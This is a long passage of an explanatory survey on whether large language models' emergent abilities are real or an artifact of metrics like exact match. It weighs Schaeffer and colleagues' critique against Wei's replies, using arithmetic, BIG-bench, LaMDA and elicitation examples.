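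Without independence, the shortcut of raising one average p to the power L fails. Suppose p is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, which averages 0.7. On 20-token answers, the shortcut gives an exact-match score of 0.0008. The real score is about 0.18, because the model gets more than a third of the easier answers entirely right. A mix of easy and hard questions therefore makes the score start rising earlier and rise more gradually.

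The shortcut can also overestimate the exact-match score. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports on one class of addition problems in which the model reads numbers in chunks from left to right. The model always got the first three digits of the answer right, which made up the first token, and always got the fourth digit wrong. If the answer had just two tokens, average token accuracy would be 0.5 and the shortcut would give an exact-match score of 25%, but the real score would be zero. The example also shows that L should be the number of tokens, which may be far smaller than the number of digits.

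Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, examined how accuracy falls as tasks get longer. They sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with eight tasks that included reversing lists and multiplying numbers. They report that a formula with independent, equally likely errors fits the results poorly. In their own account, small inaccuracies accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens seriously compete with the right one. When q is 2, it reduces to

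accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × n²))

where n is the length of the task. With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 92% at length 20, 46% at length 40 and 14% at length 80. A constant error rate that also gives 92% at length 20 would give 96%, 84% and 71% at the other three lengths. The formula fitted nearly all their results but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model switches methods as the numbers get longer, since the formula worked again when the prompt imposed one procedure.

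These experiments vary task length rather than model size, so they test the shortcut more directly than they test scaling curves. But the critique would still hold if their formula were right. At length 40, noise rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 would give accuracies of 6%, 46% and 99.8%, so steady reductions in noise would still produce a steep rise in accuracy.

In another experiment, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and had them keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on. Earlier mistakes were part of the reason. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models did worse on later ones. Recent models that reason before answering did not show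 this effect.

The tendency of one error to make later errors more likely matters less for exact match than for edit distance, because the first error already reduces the exact-match score to zero. It affects edit distance by making errors cluster. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the record contained no errors, and that kind of decline does lower exact match on long answers.

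In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest using separate error rates for the few tokens an answer depends on and the many that follow easily from context. If each of an answer's 100 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is right 37% of the time. If only nine tokens have that risk, it is right 91% of the time. The proposal combines other people's results, and the paper acknowledges that no single benchmark has yet supplied all the quantities in it.

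### Is progress on the task itself gradual?

The argument depends mostly on this premise. Scaling laws do not establish it, because they describe average loss on ordinary text, of which arithmetic is a tiny part.

In the simple model, exact match equals e^(−L × loss), so the change in loss can be calculated from the scores. Accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 8% to 80% between GPT-3's two largest models, which under this model requires the loss on the answers to fall by a factor of about 11, whatever L is. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies that text loss falls by only 18% between the same two models. To produce the larger fall, the exponent a would have to be about 0.93 for addition, compared with 0.076 for text.

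A smaller exponent would not produce so steep a rise. On a logarithmic axis, longer answers shift the rise towards larger models without making it steeper, because only a determines the steepness. With a = 0.076, a tenfold increase in parameters could never raise exact match by more than about 6 percentage points, however long the answers were. Compounding errors alone therefore cannot turn the familiar scaling law into the published jump. Something specific to arithmetic must have improved much faster than the models' general ability to predict text.

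A model may have improved more gradually than its headline scores suggest. If the answer takes three tokens, an exact-match score of 8% corresponds to a 0.43 probability of getting each token right, and a score of 80% to a probability of 0.93. The scoring rule turns a roughly twofold improvement into a tenfold one. If the model writes the answer as one token, the score is the probability of that token, which must itself have risen tenfold.

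Where the loss on a task's answers is available, it is not always smooth. Wei found a large kink in the loss on the correct answer when models transliterate words into the International Phonetic Alphabet. On modified arithmetic, he found the loss only slightly smoother than the score. For multiple-choice exams, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the probability of the correct option and the Brier score both start to improve at a particular pretraining loss, as accuracy does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples.

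Total loss can fall smoothly as models grow even if they acquire thousands of small skills abruptly, as long as each skill appears at a different model size. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, in which text consists of discrete subtasks and larger networks learn more of them. They also mention that the power law itself may have breaks, and accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

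### From gradual to predictable

In Schaeffer and colleagues' own mathematical model, a score can change smoothly with N and still be hard to predict from small models, although they often write "smooth, continuous, predictable" as though the three went together. The formulas for exact match and edit distance are both smooth functions of N, and someone who knew the constants and had a large enough test could predict either score. Exact match is harder to predict in practice because small models' scores are too low to measure, while their edit distances are measurable.

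A forecast of p also has to be very accurate to be useful. If a researcher expects p to reach 0.95 on 20-token answers and it reaches only 0.90, exact match is 12% instead of the expected 36%. For small errors, the percentage error in exact match is roughly L times the percentage error in p.

Under the simple model, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line, which researchers can extend to predict how larger models will perform. Hu and colleagues found that some tasks followed such a line. Other tasks showed what they call accelerated emergence, in which the curve is smooth but bends toward faster improvement. A line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones on these tasks.

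Wei writes that a smooth measure would be very significant if it let researchers predict when a score will rise sharply, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. Later attempts at such prediction have had some success, though they have limits too. Windows on Theory points to a difficulty that better measurement may not remove. Predicting success on a complex task from its parts requires knowing the parts, and for many real tasks nobody knows how to break them down before a model has solved them.

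## Tests of the critique on real models

### Checks made before the critique

Researchers suspected that scoring rules made abilities look emergent before anyone called emergent abilities a mirage. In 2022, the BIG-bench team and Wei et al. both found that the probability of the right answer improves more smoothly than the score. Wei et al. checked six tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jump, and on all six the small models were making progress that their scores did not show.

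Three of the tasks require a written answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, even as their loss was falling. But Wei and colleagues describe an "elbow" in the loss at the model size where the score starts to rise sharply, so the models really did start to improve faster at about that point.

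The other three tasks are multiple choice, and the hidden progress on them is harder to interpret because the loss decreased for the wrong options as well as the right one. This was possible, even though the probabilities add up to 1, because the larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model answers two-option questions by choosing an option at random and giving it a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the right option is 2.31. A larger model that gives each option 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69, but is no better at identifying the right option. In the LaMDA models, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at about the size where accuracy rose, so some of the earlier progress may have been a decline in overconfidence.

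### Arithmetic rescored

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into testable predictions. They used four models in the GPT-3 family that were publicly available from OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two solved examples, then had it multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. On answers four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, performance improved gradually, so only the metric can explain the difference between the two curves.

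The smoothness of the second curve is harder to judge because it has only four points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that wide gaps between model sizes make progress look abrupt, but they can also make it look gradual, because a jump between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters would appear as a steady climb. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that the edit-distance curves are uneven at several answer lengths. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues compared their mathematical model with the data only qualitatively, with no error bounds or statistical tests.

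Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with adding. If each digit is a token, a model that answers with a random four-digit number gets about 0.4 of the four digits right on average. A model that gets the leading digit right by estimating and guesses the rest averages about 1.3. The second model has learned something useful about the size of the answer without learning to carry.

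Schaeffer and colleagues next generated more questions to measure very low accuracies. All four models did better than chance on both tasks. The survey objects that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these results on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a jump look smooth. According to the survey, accuracy on the longer answers still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model.

The critique predicts this jump, because an exact-match score should rise steeply even if the model improves gradually. The extra questions tested whether small models score zero or just close to it, and a logarithmic axis suits that purpose. The result is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do these sums, but it does not make the jump in accuracy "evaporate", the word Schaeffer and colleagues use in the caption.

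Their last prediction was that accuracy would fall by a roughly constant factor with each digit added to the answer, while edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Both results matched the prediction. In multiplication, though, a one-digit product can only come from small factors, so problems with longer answers are also harder, and the drop in accuracy could come from either the length or the difficulty.

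### Counting metrics in BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they analysed published BIG-bench results. They argued that if the jumps in performance reflect real changes in the models, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric. Using the emergence score, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In hand-labelled data, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases.

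The first result is weaker than it sounds. Judging by their names, eight of the 39 metrics measure bias or fairness, which are not abilities. Several others appear to be designed for a single task, so they have very few chances to show a jump.

The labels come from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and 12 methods of prompting or training. Schaeffer and colleagues used the BIG-bench tasks. If each task counts once, 92% is about 62 of the 67.

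To interpret that figure, one has to know how many of the tasks that did not jump use the same two metrics. Suppose BIG-bench had exactly 200 tasks:

| Tasks scored by the two metrics | Share of these that jump | Share of the other tasks that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 62 of 100 (62%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| 184 of 200 | 62 of 184 (34%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

In both rows, 92% of the jumps occur under the two metrics. In the upper row, a task is far more likely to jump if it is scored with one of them, while in the lower row the metric makes almost no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not give the real share of tasks scored with these metrics in their text, so readers can infer little from the 92% alone about whether the metrics cause the jumps.

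They add that BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the lack of jumps under the other metrics supports their view. This is a better argument, but it requires comparing metrics on the same task.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA's outputs, which are available through BIG-bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's scores jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Because the tasks and models stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence for the multiple-choice side of the critique.

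The test is also very small. The survey reports only three tasks on which changing the metric removed a jump. It reports no jump on a fourth, Swahili proverbs, even under multiple-choice grade, although Wei's list includes that task as emerging in the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. Choosing tasks because they jump also biases the comparison slightly, since some of them will have jumped partly by chance and may not do so under a second metric.

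A more serious problem is that the Brier score, like the loss, improves when a model becomes less overconfident. When the ignorant model in the earlier example goes from assigning 0.99 to a random option to assigning 0.5 to each, its Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25. Wei and colleagues had seen probabilities become less extreme in this LaMDA family. The smooth Brier curves could therefore combine a slow improvement in calibration with a later, faster improvement in telling the options apart. Plotting the difference in probability between right and wrong options would help separate the two. In other models, researchers have found jumps on multiple-choice exams that persist under the Brier score.

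### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They chose image models because they knew of no abrupt gains in vision.

Schaeffer and colleagues began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, the squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a stricter score, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For particular cutoffs, this score stayed low and then rose abruptly.

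"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports a similar test on networks that classify handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size. When a network scored only if it classified every image in a set of up to five correctly, its score jumped with size instead.

These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but they cannot show that this happened in language models. Their results resemble the published curves only in shape. For instance, Schaeffer and colleagues set the character results beside a GPT-3 curve on MMLU, but MMLU scores each question separately and doesn't require several correct answers in a row.

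The vision experiments support the critique's argument about exact match much better than its argument about multiple choice. A network classifies a single image correctly if it gives the correct class more probability than any other, which is the same rule as multiple-choice grade. Yet accuracy on single images rose smoothly, so a cut-off isn't enough by itself to produce a jump.

### Could the jumps be luck?

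Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that claims of emergence may suffer from the multiple comparisons problem, in which a few of very many scaling curves jump by chance. Their figures imply 88,000 combinations. If one in a thousand of these looked like a breakthrough by chance, there would be 88 false breakthroughs, more than the 67 BIG-bench tasks on Wei's list.

The real number of curves is probably far smaller, because few tasks use close to 40 metrics. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered BIG-bench's published results and filtered out, among others, tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. This left 134 tasks and six model families. With one metric per task, that makes about 800 curves, and at the same rate, chance would produce less than one false breakthrough. The argument therefore depends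 heavily on the rate of false breakthroughs, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not estimate.

The rate must also vary with the size of the test. On the 32 questions of the logical arguments task, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On the 2,000 sums that GPT-3 attempted, the standard error is at most about one point. Luck could easily produce an apparent jump on the small test, but it cannot explain a rise from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition.

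Ye and colleagues provide some evidence against luck as a general explanation. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. On held-out results, it explained 94% of the variance for the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and 95% for the rest. Pure noise would be unpredictable. (Part of that 94% may come simply from learning which tasks are hard.)

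Modified arithmetic, one of BIG-bench's leading breakthrough tasks, was among the most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect that their network's training data included the same jump with other models or other numbers of examples. A jump that occurred by chance would be unlikely to recur across those settings.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Phonetic transliteration is the clearest counterexample among the 2022 tasks. Wei found a kink in the loss on this task, and because loss is a continuous metric, the scoring rule cannot have caused it. The task does not fit the description in *Agentic Large Language Models* of loss and token probabilities following a smooth power law across scales.

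The largest LaMDA models were also trained on much more text. The 29-billion-parameter model was trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. Some of the kink may therefore come from the extra data, but that would still be a change in the models rather than in how they were scored.

Other counterexamples involve metrics that give partial credit for written answers. For example, performance on three tasks still jumped when Wei and colleagues rescored them with such metrics. They left out word unscrambling and one other task because credit for individual words makes no sense there. The survey also cites Jacob Steinhardt, who found a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

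The survey counts these cases as jumps under continuous metrics, which is not quite right. BLEU depends only on the words a model writes, so it can miss changes in the probabilities behind them. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue in their appendix that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. It takes the geometric mean of the rates at which single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words match the reference. An answer with no matching run of four therefore scores zero, even a perfect three-word answer. In their simulations, BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

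This defence works better for short answers than for long ones. Suppose each word of a long translation is independently right with probability p. A run of four words is then right with probability p⁴, and BLEU is roughly p^2.5, which is 0.18 when p is 0.5 and 0.41 when p is 0.7. Exact match on 20 tokens rounds to zero at both values, so BLEU is much more lenient. A long text scores as low as 0.01 only when p is about 0.16. If BLEU on long texts jumps from near zero, the accuracy of individual words has probably improved quickly too. The appendix also leaves out BLEURT, another metric that Wei and colleagues used, which has a trained model rate how close an answer is to the target.

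Wei's favourite counterexamples, taken from papers on U-shaped scaling and on GPT-4, are tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Compounding errors cannot explain this pattern, because if the probability of each correct token rises steadily, exact match must rise too, however slowly. A real decline means the models are getting worse at the task over that range, which contradicts the critique's premise of gradual improvement.

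Wei doubts that any change of metric or plot would make a curve that dips and then recovers look smooth or predictable. His point about predictability is stronger than his point about smoothness. Such a curve can be quite smooth, but anyone who extended its falling part would have forecast a further decline.

### How much the critique claims

In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues describe the choice of metric as only "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and they deny claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities".

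Schaeffer made a stronger claim in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments do not justify the word "only". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also could not rescore much of the original evidence. They did not have PaLM's outputs, which they needed to rescore the 42 BIG-bench tasks that emerged only in PaLM. Their direct tests on language models covered two kinds of arithmetic and a few LaMDA tasks. They did not test any of the 12 prompting and training methods on Wei's list, such as chain-of-thought prompting.

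## What it means for a model to have an ability

Quanta Magazine points out that both sides accept that large language models can complete tasks that smaller ones cannot. They disagree about what kind of change explains this, partly because "ability" can refer to something inside the network, a score on a test, or what a person can get done with the model.

Researchers measure ability in degrees, although the word "ability" suggests that a model either has it or doesn't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats ability as the probability that a model solves a given task. It sets one cut-off near zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves the task reliably. If that probability rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.95 as models grow, people will at some point start to say that the models "can do" the task, even though there was no sudden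 change.

### Three things that can be abrupt

A network's output can change abruptly even when its internals change gradually. In a 2023 essay on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes networks that he and his colleagues trained to compute a parity, which is whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a bit string is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions count. The error and the loss dropped abruptly during training, but the weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually.

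Partial knowledge of a parity is worth nothing. If five positions count and a network has found four of them, it still gets only half of all random strings right, because the fifth bit reverses the answer half the time. The loss is a continuous metric, so nobody can blame this jump on exact match, yet someone who inspected the weights could have seen progress before the drop. (The experiment followed networks through training and did not compare finished models of different sizes.)

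Conversely, a score can rise gradually even when each underlying change is abrupt. If a quiz covers 1,000 separate facts, and a model either knows a fact or doesn't, with each fact appearing at a different model size, the score rises by only a tenth of a point at a time. Real models may learn somewhat like this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model learns almost nothing from a source of facts that makes up too small a share of its training text. The frequency a fact needs in order to be learned falls as a power of model size, so larger models learn rarer facts.

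A model's usefulness can jump when its score barely changes. Suppose a firm's clerks check every sum a model produces unless its error rate is below one in 1,000. Models with accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.95% would look almost identical on a scaling curve, but the clerks could stop checking only with the last. If the metric is badly chosen, the score can also jump while usefulness grows gradually. For example, if translations were marked by exact match, successive models could all score zero for a long time even as readers understood more and more of their output.

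### Does only the right answer count?

Wei's main reply to the metric-artifact critique is that a metric should reflect how useful an answer is. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little point in giving it partial credit, and he thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He also argues that researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so it should measure the behaviour people care about. On this view, a jump in exact match is a jump in what matters, regardless of how the token probabilities changed beforehand.

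The Stanford group starts from the intuition that some wrong answers are better than others. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, says the partial-credit metric measures how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. This differs from numerical closeness because counting correct digits ignores how far off a wrong digit puts the answer. Wei is right that somebody has to choose a rule for partial credit, and that the choice is not obvious. But researchers can learn something about a model even from a rule that is a poor guide to usefulness, because a model that regularly gets two digits out of three has learned something that a model answering −9.34 has not.

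Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the task and the metric are separate choices in building a benchmark. If the task is addition, for example, choosing exact match as the metric is a judgment about which answers deserve credit. A researcher can create or remove a jump in scores by changing the metric while the model's outputs stay the same, so the jump may be the researcher's creation and not a property of the model family. Wei's reply does not really contradict this, because someone can believe that only the correct sum is worth anything and also that the models approached it gradually.

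The argument also creates a problem for the critics, because if the choice of metric can create a jump, it can also create a smooth curve. Any rising curve becomes a straight line if you stretch the vertical axis by the right amount at each height, so it is easy to find some metric that makes the improvement look smooth. Exact match has the advantage that people scored sums this way long before anyone asked how the results change with model size, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance to test an explanation of jumps they already knew about. They can answer that some of their smoother metrics were already in use in BIG-bench. Teachers also give partial credit all the time.

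Prediction would be a better test than naturalness, and Wei himself accepts it. A smooth measure is not much use as a warning if someone can find it only after seeing the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

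### A program, a translation and a proof

Arithmetic suits Wei's reply unusually well, because a sum has one right answer and a near miss is rarely useful.

A computer program with a missing bracket may not run at all. To someone who can't program, it is worthless, while a programmer may be glad to have it and fix the bracket in seconds. So the value of a near miss depends on who receives it. It also matters whether the user can check the result. A computer can run tests on a program automatically, which lets the user request many programs and keep one that passes:

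| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

A model that writes a working program in 1% of its attempts looks like a failure on an ordinary benchmark, though it is already fairly useful to someone who has good tests and can afford 100 attempts. Wei is right here that only a working program counts, but the usual score allows one attempt, so it shows the ability later than such a user could start using it.

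His reply is weakest for translation. Two good translators rarely write the same sentence, so exact match would fail most correct translations, and a reader gains something from every phrase that is translated correctly. Partial credit seems to suit translation better, but it doesn't fully measure a translation's value either. If a translation drops the word "not" from the warning on a medicine bottle, it becomes dangerous, but its score on a word-matching metric such as BLEU hardly changes because nearly all its words still match the reference.

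A mathematical proof is closer to the program. An argument with nineteen valid steps and one false one is not a proof, although an expert may be able to repair it. Barak relies on this kind of case when he denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage. He accepts the Stanford analysis and makes the same point about gradual progress with his own comparison to an athlete clearing a hurdle. But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several things right in a row, and one mistake can invalidate everything after it. The steep rise then comes from the task itself rather than from the choice of a strict metric.

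Barak explains why a jump can matter even when the model has improved gradually at each step, but his argument does not show that the model improved this way. Grading the steps one at a time could settle that question for a particular set of proofs. Wei and colleagues observe that strict scoring of final answers cannot explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that, in his reading of the literature, jumps remain even in one-step predictions. If so, compounding errors cannot fully explain the jumps.

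Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. Researchers would need to find a mechanism inside the network that is much simpler than the full list of weights and still predicts the network's behaviour. Without one, "emergence" mostly describes the observer's surprise. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, imagines that people had only ever built large models. They could not apply Wei's definition, which requires small models for comparison, but they would still need to explain how the abilities arose. He is right that comparing sizes does not explain an ability, but a developer still needs that comparison when deciding whether to train a larger model than any tested so far.

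### What a prompt brings out

People who agree on the metric can still disagree about whether a model has an ability, because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, finetuning or tools a tester uses to get a model to show what it can do. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was trained only to predict text. Barak recounts that its developers tested whether it could recognise the sentiment of a sentence by comparing how likely it was to continue with "very positive" or "very negative". A tester who had not thought of this comparison could easily have concluded that the model could not recognise sentiment.

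Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on four-digit addition from 4% to 25.5%. If having the ability means getting at least 10% of the problems right, whether the model can add four-digit numbers depends on the prompt.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which a suitable prompt or an adjustment to the network's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through more training. A single failure is weak evidence about a model's capabilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item because the wording is ambiguous or because the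 scoring program misreads its answer.

A latent ability could produce a misleading jump in the scaling curve. If models of every size can do a task to some extent, but only large ones respond to the tester's prompt, the jump shows the size at which the prompt starts to work. Finetuning can bring out abilities in models too small to show them when prompted, and researchers have used it to forecast jumps.

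### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, made elicitation central to the dispute. Most of the 2022 evidence came from few-shot prompting, which relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

According to the survey, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effects of solved examples, instruction finetuning and chain-of-thought prompting. When they removed the solved examples, the emergent abilities disappeared and the models did only slightly better than guessing. The two exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests the forms of language more than reasoning.

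Instruction-finetuned models are a difficulty for this account because they do many tasks without seeing an example. Lu and colleagues think finetuning probably makes the models use in-context learning implicitly. They conclude, in a passage Havlík quotes, that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". The claim about finetuning needs separate evidence, because a model that simply had the ability would also succeed without examples.

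Removing the examples also removes information about what the tester wants. Without them, a pretrained model might reasonably follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer. So a score near chance may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the prompt did not make the task clear. Examples can both teach a task and show which task is wanted, and the balance varies. Nobody could learn to carry digits from two solved sums, so in arithmetic the examples mostly point the model towards something it can already partly do. GPT-3's results support this, since its 4% on four-digit addition without examples is hundreds of times better than random guessing.

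The survey objects that models have advanced so far since the study that the study's findings may no longer be relevant. It cites OpenAI's o3 scoring 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Such scores show how much later models can do, but they are little evidence of where the ability comes from. Developers had trained those models extensively after pretraining, so Lu and colleagues' explanation of finetuned models, whether or not it is correct, would also apply to them.

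Havlík objects on more philosophical grounds that Lu and colleagues seem to want an ability that comes from the model alone, when a language model does nothing without an input. He argues that no line separates the instruction, the examples and the question at the level of individual neurons, so the resulting behaviour belongs to the network as a whole. This argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to a prompt that contained the answer, and nobody would then credit the model with solving the problem. Testers have good reason to care how much a prompt reveals, even if its parts can't be separated at the level of neurons.

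A simpler objection is that small models receive the same examples and don't benefit from them. Lu and colleagues may have explained how large models do these tasks, but not why only large models can use the examples. In-context learning could itself be an ability that appears abruptly. The survey describes work by Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that when a network learns to attend to just a few relevant tokens, a step that underlies several forms of in-context learning, its performance plateaus and then jumps. Better attention speeds up the rest of the learning, which in turn improves attention. But that jump happens over the course of training, in simplified tasks, and the survey also notes that in-context learning need not improve abruptly. The finding therefore doesn't establish that a jump occurs at a particular model size.

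If Lu and colleagues are right, there are far fewer surprises to explain. Scores on dozens of tasks would jump because one underlying skill had improved, and researchers could try to track that skill directly. Whether they could then predict the jumps would depend on how the skill grows.

### Reasoning aloud and choosing a letter

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, makes it even harder to choose how to elicit an ability. Wei regards it as a leading example of emergence because, compared with answering directly, it makes small models perform worse and large models perform much better. His explanation is that small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning, so the steps they write lead to wrong answers.

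This reversal doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Suppose a model gets a problem right 10% of the time when it answers directly, and that a written solution takes five steps, all of which must be correct. If the model gets each step right half the time, the written solution succeeds only 3% of the time, which is worse than answering directly. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. The two methods break even at about 63% per step, and a model family could pass that point while improving gradually. The direct answers would also improve, which moves the break-even point but does not remove it.

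Large models gain from more than extra steps. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which the solved examples gave the answer first and an explanation afterwards. This too helped only at large scale, in the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. A model that follows such examples answers before it explains, so it cannot benefit from its own working. It more likely benefits from the explanations in the prompt, which fits Lu and colleagues' emphasis on in-context learning.

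The answer format can also hide knowledge. Many multiple-choice tests label the options A to D and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. A model might complete a plain sentence with the right fact but fail to connect that fact with its letter. For example, a model might be able to supply the right fact for 80 out of 100 questions but always give A the highest probability. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, it scores 25%, the same as guessing. A slightly larger model with the same knowledge that can also match facts to letters would score about 85%, including correct guesses on the other 20 questions.

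GPT-3's results are at least compatible with this. Its scores rose smoothly on trivia questions, where it wrote out its answers, and jumped on MMLU, where it chose among options. But MMLU's questions are also harder, which could explain the difference.

Elhady and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that a model's handling of the prompt can limit its score. According to the survey, they continued training Llama 2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters, in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version on only the new language and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the version trained with some English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other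 never made a similar gain.

To find out why, Elhady and colleagues wrote a wordless test of in-context learning, in which the model has to infer a task from examples alone, such as picking the largest number in a list. The version without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the version with English kept more than 94% of it. The version without English also immediately began to get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its top-ranked options changed only at around step 3,000. The experiment shows that two models can predict a language equally well but differ in how well they use a prompt. It does not isolate the effect of the answer format, because models that predict Basque text equally well may not have equal knowledge of the tested facts.

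### What a claim of emergence should specify

Anyone who reports an emergent ability should be able to answer four questions:

1. Which metric? The report should say whether near misses earn credit, how many attempts the model gets, and whether a near miss would be any use to the person asking.
2. Which elicitation? Testers often develop a prompt on large models and then give it to small ones. A fair comparison would also try examples, instructions and answer formats that suit the small models.
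3. Which measure of scale? Parameters and training compute can give different answers, as they do for Gopher and Chinchilla. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.
4. Abrupt in what? A jump in a score is evidence about the network's internal workings, or about what people can do with the model, only with further argument.

The claim "GPT-3 suddenly learned to add" omits how addition was tested and which models were compared. More fully, accuracy on three-digit addition rose tenfold between the two largest GPT-3 models when the prompt included solved examples and answers were scored by exact match. The two models differ in parameters but not in the amount of training text. This result leaves open whether anything inside the models changed suddenly.

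## Abilities plotted against pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, whereas parameter count and training compute measure what the developer put into it. A small model can reach the same loss as a large one if it trains on enough data. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scores higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, although Meta used less compute, because LLaMA trained on more and better-filtered text. This result looks like an anomaly on a graph of score against size, but may not on a graph of score against loss.

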